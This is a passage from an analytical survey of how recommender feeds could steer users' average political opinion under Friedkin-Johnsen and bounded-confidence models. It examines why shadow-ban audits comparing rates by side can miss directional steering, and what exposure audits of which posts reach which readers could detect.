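After 365 simulated days, the average opinion was 9 percent higher on the election network than it would have been without hiding, and 12 percent higher on the Gilets Jaunes network. These are relative changes, so a 9 percent rise from an average of 0.5 would be 0.045 on the scale. The change was uneven across users. On the election network, the 75th percentile moved from 0.65 to 0.75 and a new cluster formed near 0.8. Hiding stayed at its limit all year because the platform had to keep shielding the relatively few users with high opinions from being pulled down. On the Gilets Jaunes network, the policy for raising the average produced nearly the same final distribution as a policy for making opinions as spread out as possible, so someone who saw only the outcome might have taken it for polarization without a direction.

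Chen and Zaman then checked the policy as an auditor might, by comparing the rates at which the platform shadow banned users on each side on the first day. They counted a user as shadow banned if the platform hid any of the user's posts from at least one follower. On the election network, the rates were nearly identical, though slightly higher for Republicans, whom the policy was meant to help. On the Gilets Jaunes network, the platform shadow banned the movement's supporters at almost three times the rate of its opponents, even though the policy was meant to raise support for the movement. An auditor who relied on these counts would have cleared the platform in the first case and accused it of bias against the movement in the second.

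This count is generous to the platform because it treats hiding an author from one follower in a thousand the same as hiding the author from everyone. Chen and Zaman also report it for only one day and in one direction. But real audits use comparable measures. The Twitter audit by Jaidka and colleagues counted an account as shadow banned if any one restriction applied. After controlling for incivility, bot-like behavior and network size, it found little evidence that Twitter singled out right-wing accounts. Their later article, *Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023), found that political topics from both left and right made an account's replies more likely to be demoted. Ibrahim and Girmay's TikTok audit found no gap in reach between the sides. It measured each video's peak views per thousand followers and took the median video for each account, which combines all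 of an author's readers into one number. Such results are evidence against crude suppression of one side, which is what most people accuse platforms of, but they would look much the same if a platform were choosing which readers each author reached.

Unequal rates are just as hard to interpret. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) examines 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of those who had shared a Trump hashtag and 4.5 percent of those who had shared a Biden one. The Trump group had also posted four times as many links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced panels of ordinary people rated the sites. A politically neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced a large gap. The study does not rule out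 bias, but the gap alone cannot establish it.

### Why the counts came out even

Chen and Zaman explain the neutral appearance with a smaller simulation. Eleven users are arranged in a line, with opinions of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each follows their immediate neighbors and posts once a day. The confidence limit is slightly above 0.1, so neighbors can influence each other. To raise the average opinion, the platform hides each user's posts only from the neighbor with the next higher opinion. Users then see posts only from neighbors with higher opinions, so no one can lower anyone else's opinion, and the average rises from about 0.5 to about 0.6 over the year.

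Everyone except the user at the top has a neighbor above them, so the platform shadow bans ten of the eleven users: all six at or below 0.5 and four of the five above it. In a line of 101 users, it would shadow ban all 51 at or below 0.5 and 49 of the 50 above it. The rates are nearly equal because almost everyone, on either side of 0.5, has a follower slightly above them. The policy's direction depends on which follower stops seeing the posts, and the count doesn't include that.

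On the Twitter networks, the platform can hide only the links that pull hardest, so the rates depend on where those links are. With a confidence limit of 0.1, a hidden author is never more than 0.1 below the reader. The two can be on opposite sides only if both are between 0.4 and 0.6, so most hidden links must connect people on the same side. The side with more of the strong downward links will lose more posts. The threefold difference could arise if supporters of the Gilets Jaunes posted more than opponents, or followed each other more densely. Chen and Zaman attribute such reversals to network structure and the distribution of opinions in general, and do not separate the possible causes.

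### What carries over to the Friedkin-Johnsen model

If the attention freed by hiding an author returns to the reader's own opinion, the rule for raising the average opinion in both models is to hide authors who pull their readers' opinions down. Under bounded confidence, the calculation leaves out authors beyond the confidence limit.

Chen and Zaman also tested how much their results depend on that limit by rerunning the simulations with five confidence limits, from 0.01 to 1, and three strengths of persuasion. The policy raised the average opinion in all fifteen combinations, and the gain grew steadily with stronger persuasion. A limit of 1 covers the whole opinion scale, so nobody ignores anybody and every author's pull grows with distance, as in the FJ model. The steering effect therefore doesn't rely on people ignoring distant opinions. Even at that limit, people in the simulation have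 no innate opinion holding them back, unlike people in the FJ model. They also move faster if they follow more authors, whereas in the FJ model each person averages what they read.

The percentages do not carry over between the bounded-confidence simulations and the FJ model. In the FJ model, the size of the shift depends on people's susceptibilities, which the simulations do not include. The simulations also stop after a year, when opinions are still moving slowly, while the FJ figures in the table describe where opinions settle.

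The same caution applies to the thresholds in Chen and Zaman's sensitivity tests. When the platform could hide no more than half of the posts on any one link, it achieved very little. In the four-user FJ network, however, hiding half of A's posts from B and half of C's posts from D raises the average to 0.538, producing 40 percent of the effect of hiding them all. Light demotion of many links could therefore add up in the FJ model even if it fails under bounded confidence, and an auditor who looks only for heavy hiding could miss it. Chen and Zaman also found that raising the limit on total hiding beyond 10 percent brought no further gain, which they attribute to the limited number of critical links at any time. The gains must level off in the FJ model too, since a platform eventually runs out of downward pulls to remove, but the point at which this happens will depend on the network.

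It is also unclear whether equal rates would arise by themselves in the FJ model. Chen and Zaman did not require their policies to look neutral, and they report the rates by side for a confidence limit of 0.1, where nearly all influence stays within a side. In the FJ model, an author's pull on a reader grows with the gap between their opinions, so a platform that wants to move opinion right would usually gain most by hiding left-wing authors from right-wing readers. If it hid whatever worked best, it would often hide more left-wing authors, and an auditor could detect this by counting. To pass the check, the platform would have to take the check into account when choosing which links to hide.

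### What equal totals leave open

A steering policy can pass an audit of equal rates because the audit does not weight lost attention by its effect on opinion. Let h_ij be the attention author j loses in reader i's feed, equal to the influence weight w_ij times the share of j's posts hidden from i. The audit adds up h_ij over all pairs with a left author, does the same for right authors, and compares the two totals. When the platform hides only a small share of posts, the change in the average opinion is also a sum over the h_ij, but each is multiplied by c_i λ_i (z_i − z_j), the sensitivity formula of the previous section. The two totals would determine this change only if the multiplier were the same for every pair with an author on a given side.

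In the four-user network it is not even of the same sign.

| Hidden link | Side of author | Side of reader | Effect on the average per unit of hidden attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A from B | left | left | +0.056 |
| B from C | left | right | +0.078 |
| B from A | left | left | −0.037 |
| C from D | right | right | +0.037 |
| C from B | right | left | −0.078 |
| D from C | right | right | −0.056 |

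The left and the right each include some authors whose posts the platform can hide to raise the average opinion and others whose posts it can hide to lower it. The platform can therefore meet any quota of hidden left and right posts, up to some limit, and still choose which way the average moves.

Passing the check reduces how much a platform can steer opinion. Without an audit, a platform that wants to raise the average would put all its hiding on the link from B to C, for an effect of 0.078 per unit. If it must hide equal amounts of left and right posts, its best option is to split the hiding between that link and the one from C to D, which gives 0.057, or 26 percent less. If it must also affect equal numbers of left and right readers and hide nothing across sides, it can only hide A's posts from B and C's posts from D, for an effect of 0.046, or 40 percent below the unconstrained figure.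 These percentages come from one small network, but they suggest that a neutrality check in the FJ model makes steering less efficient without preventing it.

An auditor could ask for more totals. Counting by the sides of both author and reader gives four totals and removes the ambiguity about posts that cross sides, since a left author always pulls a right reader down the scale. Author-reader pairs on the same side stay ambiguous, and the two opposite policies affect only those pairs. Dividing the scale into ten groups instead of two gives a hundred totals and leaves only pairs within the same group ambiguous. In the FJ model, such close pairs have weak pulls, so a table this fine would show most of the effect of direction, though not differences in leverage. It would work less well against Chen and Zaman's policies, which hide only authors within a tenth of the scale from the reader.

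Adding totals without regard to opinions achieves much less. *Rebalancing Social Feed to Minimize Polarization and Disagreement* (Cinus, Gionis and Bonchi, 2023) uses the FJ model to adjust how often each followed account appears in a feed, while keeping every reader's total attention fixed and adding no new links. This fixes one total per reader, many more than any neutrality check imposes, yet the algorithm still lowered the combined polarization and disagreement on real networks. On a network the size of the election sample, 30,000 fixed totals would leave more than 814,000 link weights free to vary.

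This problem also arises in research on fair classifiers, where *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) calls a classifier gerrymandered if it looks fair on each listed group but treats some combination of groups very unequally. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) repeats the 2017 paper's toy example, in which people are blue or green and male or female, and the classifier accepts only blue men and green women. Blue and green people are accepted at the same rate, as are men and women, but blue women and green men are always rejected. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* also proves that checking all such combinations is computationally hard in the worst case, because the auditor doesn't know which one to look at. Someone auditing a feed for steering doesn't have to search, because the Friedkin-Johnsen model identifies the combination that matters,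 but measuring that combination is difficult.

A voting experiment also provides evidence that the arrangement of a network can tilt an outcome when the totals are equal. In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (2019), Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues had 2,520 people play a voting game in two teams, usually of 24. Each player saw a running poll of some of the other players. According to MIT News' *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters*, players earned the most if their own team reached a supermajority, less if the other team did, and nothing in a deadlock. With randomly arranged polls, each team won about a quarter of the games. When the researchers placed some members of one team among the other team's voters, the favored side won up to 60 percent of the time. The paper's mathematical analysis shows that this bias can arise even if both teams are the same size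 and every player has the same influence. However, players switched their votes to avoid a deadlock, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much reading other people's posts changes beliefs.

All of this assumes that a post's effect depends on who reads it, which isn't true in every model. In *Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernández, 2026), users treat posts as evidence about the public mood and about the people who wrote them, and want to act in line with both their own leanings and other people's actions. The total action across users then depends on the network only through the number of readers each post gets. Swapping one reader for another changes individual actions but not the expected total. To maximize the total, a platform would show right-leaning users' posts to everybody and left-leaning users' posts to nobody but themselves, and counting each side's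 readers would immediately reveal this.

The two models disagree about how a moderate conservative's post affects a committed conservative. In the FJ model, it pulls the reader toward the center. In Chitiva and Hernández's model, a right-leaning post raises the action of whoever reads it because it signals that the right is strong. If people mostly use their feeds to judge which side is winning, neutrality checks based on reach are better than the FJ model implies. If they mostly drift toward the views they read, these checks can miss the direction of steering entirely. Both probably happen, so a result from either model alone shouldn't settle how much to trust a count of reach.

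A steering policy can also go undetected by a count if its changes are small. Chiyomaru and Takemoto (2022), in *Adversarial attacks on voter model dynamics in complex networks*, use a voter model, in which people hold one of two opinions and tend to switch to the one more common among their contacts. Starting with 80 percent on one side, they strengthened every link from people who held the minority opinion and weakened every link from people who held the majority one. Changes of less than 1 percent of a link's original weight were enough to reverse the majority, while random changes of the same size had no effect. An exact count would detect this policy because it favors one side's authors throughout, but an auditor working from a sample might not notice a difference of 1 percent. Influences this small should matter much less in the FJ model, because people in the voter model have no innate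 opinions and eventually become unanimous.

### Would such a policy look odd?

An obvious objection is that nobody would call this a rule. A policy that hides Ada from Ben but not from Cleo, and changes who is hidden from whom every morning, is unlike anything in a content policy. An engineer who found it in the code, or an inspector who saw it in the logs, would surely ask what it was for.

The objection is weaker than it would have been when platforms ranked posts by a few handwritten formulas. Feeds now routinely score each post separately for each reader. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists among its inputs how often a reader has clicked on particular kinds of post, along with an embedding of the reader, which is a list of learned numbers that summarizes them. The documentation for X's current feed, xAI's *x-algorithm*, states that the company has removed "every single hand-engineered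 feature" and most rules of thumb, leaving the scoring to its trained model. As a result, most authors reach only some of their followers, for reasons nobody wrote down, so a log in which Ben never sees Ada's posts is unremarkable.

Steering can also be done with a one-line rule instead of a table of pairs. The rule behind the policies of Chen and Zaman is to demote a post if its author's score is lower than the reader's. It mentions no party and applies the same test to readers on the left and on the right. A programmer would still have to put a political score into the system, and anyone who read the rule would want to know what the score measured. In a trained model, even this clue could disappear, leaving evidence only in the training data or the training target.

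Publishing its code leaves a platform fewer ways to hide steering. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that Elon Musk promised monthly releases with notes explaining each change, and a release that included an explicit step for moving opinions would reveal the steering. The published weights for likes, replies and so on are also a poor place to hide a bias. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* points out that a platform can't set them freely, because they also determine what the feed shows and how well it serves the business.

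The objection is strongest inside the company. Someone has to choose the target, estimate where readers and authors stand, and check that the policy works, and each step produces documents and involves colleagues who might talk. Chen and Zaman's version would leave an unusually clear trail, with a new calculation every day and the stated goal of raising the average opinion. An outsider with the complete logs could also find the pattern, but only by comparing the opinions of each hidden post's reader and author. Sorting the logs by party would show nothing unusual.

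## Where real feeds depart from the model

In the Friedkin-Johnsen (FJ) model, readers see only the accounts they follow, everybody posts and reads at every step, and nobody clicks or unfollows. Real feeds break all of these assumptions. Some departures give a platform more ways to steer opinions than the calculations so far account for, and others weaken the effect or make it harder to measure.

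### Tests of the model on people

Researchers have tested the FJ model on people more thoroughly than its rivals, though mostly in small groups. Ristache and colleagues cite Friedkin and Bullo's 2017 assessment that no other such model has been through a consistent series of human-subject experiments on how well it predicts opinion changes. Friedkin has a stake in that verdict because he helped devise the model, but *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) also describes it as experimentally validated for small and medium-sized groups. According to *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks* (2025), the validation comes from offline settings in which people talk and deliberate directly, whereas online opinions also travel through posts, reshared news and video. A good fit in a discussion group therefore supports the idea that people average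 other views with an anchor of their own, but it is weak evidence about the influence weights that a ranking system creates among strangers.

Some work on social media data tests other models. *Formal models of opinion formation and their application to real data* (Kozitsin, 2022) analyzed how the opinions of 1,660,927 users of an online social network changed. Moderate users tended to move toward the average opinion of their online friends, as the FJ model predicts, but they were less likely to do so when the gap was too large. *Predicting public opinion dynamics with the SCARDO-model* (Kozitsin, 2024) used a different model to forecast public opinion. Its forecasts were sometimes more accurate than a constant-trend forecast and sometimes less, depending on the calibration. The typical error was under one percent of "votes", which is less impressive than it sounds because public opinion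 barely changed in the data, which came from the social network VKontakte. Kozitsin attributes the shortage of practical work on such models to the difficulty of calibrating them.

The datasets researchers use with the FJ model don't fill this gap. *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates*, by Zhou, Neumann and colleagues, released one with 27,058 X accounts, almost fifty times the size of the largest earlier public dataset with measured opinions. The study uses those opinions as inputs to the model and doesn't compare the computed equilibrium with what the users thought later. For real feeds, the FJ model is therefore a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

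### What a learned ranker leaves to review

De Pasquale and colleagues describe the standard design of current recommenders. One neural network represents the reader as a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each post. A post's score for that reader is usually the dot product of the two lists, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. A fast search retrieves the posts with high scores, and a more elaborate model then ranks them.

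Suppose the lists have only two entries. For a reader with (0.8, 0.3), a post with (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.75 and a post with (0.7, 0.6) scores 0.74. If further training raises the reader's second number to 0.4, the scores become 0.76 and 0.80, and the second post moves ahead even though no rule has changed. Nobody chose what the second number stands for, and it might reflect a taste for long posts, a political leaning or a mixture of the two.

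In X's published system, a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, has replaced most of the handwritten rules. A reviewer going rule by rule can still check the filters, the weight on each kind of reaction, any multipliers, and the code that fills the candidate pool. These are worth checking because any of them could be slanted, but this review doesn't examine the transformer's predictions.

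Those predictions also depend on what the platform showed people in the past. De Pasquale and colleagues call this exposure bias. A missing click may mean that the reader wasn't interested or never saw the post. They add that models trained on such records can underrate creators who have had little exposure. If a platform hid an author from certain readers for a month, the model might predict that those readers won't react to the author's posts, and keep ranking them low after the hiding stopped. In the FJ model, opinions drift back once the platform restores the original weights, but in a real feed the weights might not recover. That would make steering easier and leave no active rule for a reviewer to find. Publishing the ranking code would not reveal this without the trained model and its training data.

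### Posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow

Real platforms can add posts as well as hide them. Adding posts makes steering easier, and the FJ model can show by how much. De Pasquale and colleagues write that recommended content makes up the overwhelming majority of what people consume online.

Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, treat the recommender as one extra author whom everybody may read and nobody can influence. This author can take any position from 0 to 1. The lowest reachable equilibrium comes from always recommending 0, and the highest from always recommending 1. If everyone has the same susceptibility λ and gives the same share b of their attention to recommended posts, the distance between these two equilibria is

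λb / (1 − λ(1 − b))

for every person. With λ = 0.5 and a tenth of attention going to recommendations, the distance is 0.091, so the average in the four-user network could end anywhere from 0.455 to 0.545. With half of all attention going to recommendations, the range widens to between 0.333 and 0.667.

Unlike hiding posts, recommending them can also move opinions outside the range of innate opinions. If everyone's innate opinion is 0.6 and recommended posts with opinion 1 take up a tenth of everyone's attention, everyone moves to 0.636. In Sprenger and colleagues' model, every user gets the same recommendation at a given moment. Choosing separately for each reader allows less conspicuous policies within the bounds, with different posts going to readers with different leverage. It doesn't widen the bounds, because the platform reaches those by showing everyone posts from the same end of the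 scale.

A platform can choose topics for a reader's timeline instead of choosing authors one by one. Zhou and colleagues extend the FJ model to such timelines with two tables. The first gives each topic's share of each reader's timeline, and the second gives each author's share of the recommended posts on each topic. Multiplying the tables gives each author's share of each reader's recommendations. For example, if 60 percent of a reader's timeline is about one topic and 40 percent about another, an author who wrote 10 percent of the recommended posts on the first and 5 percent on the second gets 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 8 percent. The model adds these shares to the follow network as extra ties, scaled so that total tie strength grows by a chosen amount, such as 10 percent. The equilibrium formula still applies.

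In an experiment on the 27,058 accounts, Zhou and colleagues let an algorithm change each topic's share of a timeline by at most 10 percentage points. With ties scaled to add 10 percent, these changes lowered the sum of polarization and disagreement by 6.6 percent. The algorithm favored controversial topics, especially political ones, apparently because they bring opposing sides into contact. When it could not adjust political topics, the reduction was 2.3 percent.

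This version of the model can't represent a feed that steers the average opinion, however. Zhou and colleagues make each extra tie work in both directions, reasoning that authors also adapt to their audience. The average expressed opinion then always equals the average innate opinion, as it does in the symmetric networks of Chitra and Musco.

If influence runs only from author to reader, changing the mix of topics in a feed can move the average opinion. Suppose half of a reader's posts are about crime, from authors who average 0.7, and half are about health care, from authors who average 0.4. Raising crime to 60 percent lifts the feed's average from 0.55 to 0.58. A reader with a susceptibility of 0.5 moves up by 0.015 before any spillover. The platform has not demoted any author or selected posts by party, but an auditor who recorded what readers saw could notice the change in topics.

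Hiding and adding posts are hard to separate in practice, because the next post in the queue takes the hidden one's place. If readers mostly engage with views like their own, the two posts may be very similar. In the four-user network, suppose posts at 0.205 replace A's posts at 0.185 in B's feed. The gap in the approximate formula is 0.02, compared with 0.185 when the freed attention returns to B's own opinion. A platform that only demotes a few posts may shift opinions much less than the earlier examples suggest, and one that also picks the replacements may shift them more. An auditor with a complete log of hidden posts would still need to know what readers saw instead.

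### Many readers and few authors

In the FJ model, everyone states an opinion at every step and reads everyone they follow. On social media, according to the "90-9-1" rule of thumb, about 90 percent of users mostly read, 9 percent contribute now and then, and 1 percent produce most of the content. Theologis and colleagues adapt the FJ model to this imbalance in their 2026 Poster-Observer model.

At each step, every user either reads the feed or doesn't, and either posts or doesn't. The influence weight w_ij applies only if reader i reads and author j posts. Otherwise, that share of i's attention returns to i's own current opinion. Theologis and colleagues justify this by arguing that a person's total attention is fixed and falls back on their existing view. That seems reasonable for someone who closes the app, but less so for someone who keeps scrolling and sees another post.

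Suppose a reader has an innate opinion of 0.2 and a susceptibility of 0.5, reads at every step, and follows a single author whose opinion stays at 0.8. If the author always posts, the reader's opinion settles at 0.5. If the author posts at random half the time, each post brings the reader's opinion to 0.5, and during silences it slips back toward 0.2, first to 0.35, then to 0.275 and so on. The opinion never settles, but over a long period it averages 0.4.

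Theologis and colleagues prove the general result that opinions in a connected network fluctuate forever if every user has some anchor and some susceptibility, innate opinions are not all the same, and reading and posting are both partly random. But the probabilities of finding opinions at different values settle into a stationary distribution.

The expected opinions follow an ordinary FJ model. Suppose i reads with probability q_i and j posts with probability p_j. On average, i then gives j a weight of q_i p_j w_ij, and the rest goes to i's own opinion. Call the matrix of these average weights W̄ and the list of expected opinions μ. Then

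μ(t+1) = (I − Λ)s + ΛW̄μ(t).

In the model, chance decides who is active at each step, independently of all earlier steps. Current opinions depend only on past activity, so they are independent of who is active at the current step, and the average of the product of weights and opinions is the product of their averages. This independence fails if people are more likely to post when they hold extreme views or feel that others agree with them. Theologis and colleagues leave that case for later work.

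Because the expected values obey the FJ equation, the earlier method for finding the effect of a visibility policy still works. If the platform hides half of the author's posts in the one-author example, the reader's long-run average opinion falls from 0.4 to 0.32. But the opinion still moves between 0.2 and 0.5, so an auditor who measures it at 0.35 can't tell whether the platform is hiding anything. Without hiding, the fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 0.11, which is larger than the shift of 0.08. Across a thousand independent readers, the standard deviation of the average would be only about 0.003. But real readers follow many of the same authors, so their opinions fluctuate together and a larger sample helps less.

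The imbalance makes steering easier by letting a steerer concentrate on relatively few authors. Theologis and colleagues give frequent posters a posting probability of 0.9, and people who mostly read a posting probability of 0.1 and a reading probability of 0.9. For the same influence weight, hiding a frequent poster from such a reader removes nine times as much attention as hiding another quiet user. But the imbalance also makes steering harder, because quiet readers pass little on to others, so changing their feeds produces less spillover than if they posted often.

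Participation can also move opinion without any change in ranking. Theologis and colleagues simulated a network of 100 people in two equal groups, with innate opinions of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Members of the first group read and posted half the time. The average opinion was about 0.48 when the second group read a lot and rarely posted, and about 0.53 when it posted a lot and rarely read. An auditor could mistake a burst of activity on one side for steering. A platform could also create such a burst, for example by sending one side more reminders to post.

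In further tests on networks of up to 1.3 million users, the researchers adjusted posting and reading rates to reduce the sum of polarization and disagreement. Changing how much people posted, which they interpret as the platform amplifying or throttling an author, worked much better than changing how much people read. These tests didn't measure whether the average opinion could be steered. Throttling an author for all readers would also be easier to detect than hiding posts from selected readers, because the author's total reach would fall.

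### Distant views and changing anchors

Kozitsin finds that people are less likely to change their opinion when it is far from their friends' opinions, which suggests that the FJ model overstates the influence of authors whose views are far from the reader's. The finding doesn't imply a sharp cutoff beyond which influence stops, like the one in Chen and Zaman's bounded-confidence simulations. For example, if doubling the gap between opinions halves the chance of a change but doubles its size, the average pull stays the same, whereas in the FJ model it would double. The evidence is also observational, and people who move toward their friends' average may be reacting to the same news as their friends.

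If people discount distant views, steering becomes weaker but harder to detect, because the most useful links to hide will more often connect people on the same side. If people instead move away from distant views, a platform using the FJ formula can steer them in the wrong direction. Hiding a hostile author would remove a push away from that author's position, so readers would end up closer to it when the platform intended to move them further away.

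Another assumption is that people return to a fixed innate opinion. Chitra and Musco describe this as the opinion someone would hold in a social vacuum, formed by background, beliefs and circumstances. But every adult has been influenced by other people, and in the 2017 tutorial the opinion people return to can come from media or other sources, which could include a feed they have read for years.

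Steering is easier when innate opinions can change, because its effect can outlast the policy. Suppose the platform in the four-user network has raised the average opinion to 0.595, all users adopt their expressed opinions as their new innate opinions, and the hiding then stops. The average settles at 0.591 instead of returning to 0.500. Full adoption is an extreme case, but partial adoption would also leave part of the shift in place. An auditor who arrived afterwards would find an unmanipulated feed and could not tell from current opinions that they had shifted.

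Follow links change too. Someone who never sees an author's posts may forget the account or unfollow it, and someone who is often recommended an author's posts may follow that author. Either would make a temporary change in the feed last longer. Users can also work against the platform by looking up an author they miss or by leaving the platform, and the FJ model has no term for these responses.

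### What people don't post

The FJ model treats the opinion a person posts as the one they hold. Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026), in *Silence and Noise*, surveyed 390 social media users and interviewed 20 about how the two differ. People with larger audiences, who posted less often and felt less support, were less likely to express their opinions. When people did speak, they often adjusted their views toward what they took to be the group's norm. These are self-reports and associations, so they don't show that a lack of support causes silence.

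If it does, a platform could quiet some users without hiding anything they write. Hiding posts that agree with them might make them feel outnumbered and stop posting. Their views would then disappear from other people's feeds, but a log of hidden posts would contain none of theirs.

Self-censorship also complicates measurement. Suppose someone's private opinion is 0.7, and they post halfway between that and what they see as the group norm. When the norm appears to be 0.5, they post at 0.6. If the platform changes the feed so that the norm appears to be 0.6, they post at 0.65 without having changed their mind. An auditor who measures opinions from posts will record a change of opinion that didn't happen, and will miss any real change among people who never post.

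A platform faces similar uncertainty when it tries to steer. *Sublinear-Time Opinion Estimation in the Friedkin--Johnsen Model* (2024) follows the usual assumption that expressed opinions are public and innate ones private. Sprenger and colleagues assume that the recommender can see every user's current opinion, because it can estimate these opinions from clicks and comments. But even if a platform knew every expressed opinion exactly, it could not predict the full effect of a change from those opinions alone. Suppose two readers have one source, an author at 0.8. The first reader has an innate opinion of 0.2 and a susceptibility of 0.5, and the second has an innate opinion of 0.4 and a susceptibility of 0.25. Both end up expressing an opinion of 0.5. If the platform hides the author and the freed attention returns to each reader's own opinion, the first reader falls to 0.2 and the second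 to 0.4.

Additional observations help less when they are coarse. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (Xing, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where an observer sees only whether each opinion is above a threshold. Xing and colleagues simulated ten people over nine steps and gave a solver the complete influence network. Each person had one of two possible starting opinions and one of four levels of stubbornness, yet more than one combination reproduced all the yes-or-no observations. They note that online discussions usually provide only a few samples per person. Their tests use synthetic data, and real data would also contain errors in the network and the labels.

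These errors weaken steering but don't rule it out. If a platform chooses among equally important links and gets the direction of each link's pull right 80 percent of the time, its wrong choices cancel part of the gain, leaving 60 percent of the effect it would have with perfect information. In practice the loss may be smaller, because mistakes are most likely when the reader and author hold similar opinions, and such pairs have little pull in the FJ model. An outside auditor has less data than the platform and can't change the feed to see how people react, so uncertainty about opinions and susceptibilities probably hinders the auditor more than the platform.

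### Drift without a steerer

The analysis so far covers only the feed's influence on readers, but readers also influence the feed, because each click helps determine what they see next. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) describes an early model of this loop by Rossi and colleagues, in which a recommender offers a single user one of two articles from opposite extremes. The user's clicks determine the next offer, and each article moves the user's opinion. The user becomes more extreme and then clicks more, which reinforces the recommender's choice and radicalizes the user without anyone intending it.

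Davidson and Ye simulate a larger system modeled on feeds such as TikTok's. The recommender uses likes, watch time and, in some runs, a video's popularity with other users. Populations that began with mostly neutral opinions were the most prone to polarization, while those already polarized did not become more so. Adding popular videos to everyone's recommendations reduced polarization. The simulations use their own update rule, so they show what an engagement loop can do under stated assumptions, not how common the effect is.

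Content creators are also part of the feedback loop. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) extends the FJ model so that creators adjust their content to the audience the recommender gives them. A recommender that always maximizes users' immediate satisfaction leads creators to form opinion clusters. One that takes more of a user's social network into account produces fewer clusters but lowers satisfaction.

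Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, calculate how strongly a platform can reward engagement before the loop may become unstable. Their recommender gets credit for matching users' opinions and pays penalties for polarization, for strong recommendations and for moving opinions away from where they would settle without it. The problem is sure to be well behaved if

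d + p > e² / 4r,

where e is the weight on engagement and d, p and r are the weights on displaced opinions, polarization and strong recommendations. (When weights differ between users or topics, e is the largest engagement weight and the others are the smallest of their kind.) Because e is squared, doubling the reward for engagement makes the required total of d and p four times as large. If engagement counts for too much, opinions in the model can grow without limit, or no best recommendation may exist. Real opinions can't grow without limit, so this is a warning of instability and not a forecast. The penalty on displaced opinions is close to a test of neutral effect, but the platform would have to compute the equilibrium without recommendations, which runs into the estimation problems already described.

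Users can resist the loop if they notice how far their views have moved. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), a user who clicks on a recommendation averages it with their innate opinion and their neighbors' opinions. A user who doesn't click follows an ordinary FJ update. A cautious user divides their probability of clicking by a fixed number whenever their opinion has moved too far from their innate one. If that number is 2, ten such steps reduce a probability of 0.5 to about 0.0005. When recommendations and neighbors' opinions are both far enough from the user's innate opinion, the probability goes to zero, and the recommender can then influence the user only through neighbors who keep clicking.

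Deliberate steering and unintended drift can have the same effect on readers, and in Sprenger and colleagues' model the same equation describes both. They differ in the goal by which the recommender chooses its position. If it must show everyone the same thing and maximizes only immediate engagement, its best choice is the current average opinion. In the earlier network of Ada, Ben and Cleo, giving a tenth of everyone's attention to such posts raises the average from 0.4833 to 0.4845. This rise is unintended. It happens because the new posts slightly reduce Ben's outsized influence, and Ben's innate opinion is below the average. Someone steering on purpose would pick a position near 1 or 0 and keep it there. Davidson and Ye report a similar contrast in a 2019 model by Perra and Rocha, where all but one of the personalization methods left evenly divided opinion unchanged, while inserting posts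 with a chosen stance quickly shifted it.

Engagement-driven drift and deliberate steering should also respond differently to a change of audience. A ranker that optimizes only for engagement has no built-in bias toward either side, so reversing every user's opinion and behavior would reverse the drift it causes. An auditor can't do that to real people, but could compare countries or issues where different sides are larger or more active. Engagement-driven drift should change direction with the audience, whereas a steerer with a fixed goal would keep pushing the same way. Deliberate steering may also reduce engagement. If the platform's own scores rank a hidden post above its replacement, the post was hidden for some reason other than predicted engagement, possibly just a spam or safety rule. This clue disappears if the steering is part of the model's training, because the scores will then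 already favor the posts the steerer wants people to see.

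## Audits that examine which posts reach whom

An exposure audit records which posts a platform shows to which accounts. In the Friedkin-Johnsen (FJ) model, the effect of hiding a post depends on who would have read it, so an exposure audit can in principle detect things that a count of hidden authors can't. How much it can detect depends on how much detail it records about readers. A good test is whether it could distinguish the two opposite policies on the four-user network. One hides A from B and C from D, which raises the average opinion, and its mirror image hides D from C and B from A, which lowers it.

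### Counting views

View counts are the coarsest exposure data. In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024) divide a tweet's views by its author's number of followers, so a tweet with 5,000 views from an author with 100,000 followers has a visibility score of 0.05. They started with 17 million tweets about military aid to Ukraine, from the winter of 2022–23, and 35 million about the 2024 US election. Excluding replies, reposts, quotes and tweets without a valid view count left 1.8 million tweets about Ukraine and 7.2 million about the election. The method compares the scores of different kinds of tweets and authors with each other, not with a baseline feed.

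The clearest difference was between tweets without links and tweets that linked to news outlets. Their median scores were 0.246 and 0.033 in the Ukraine data, and 0.056 and 0.012 in the election data. Political stance made almost no difference. The median was 0.049 for ordinary users who supported Trump and 0.048 for those who opposed him, and the two sides of the Ukraine debate also had similar scores.

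Some individual accounts differed much more. Donald Trump's median score was 0.132 and Kamala Harris's was 0.030. The news outlet The Kyiv Independent had a median of 0.084, and the Russian state outlet RT had 0.007. Galeazzi and colleagues see signs of algorithmic intervention in these gaps, partly because readers of the two outlets reposted what they saw at similar rates. But an account whose followers have mostly stopped using the platform would also score low, so a gap between two accounts is weak evidence that anyone decided to demote one of them.

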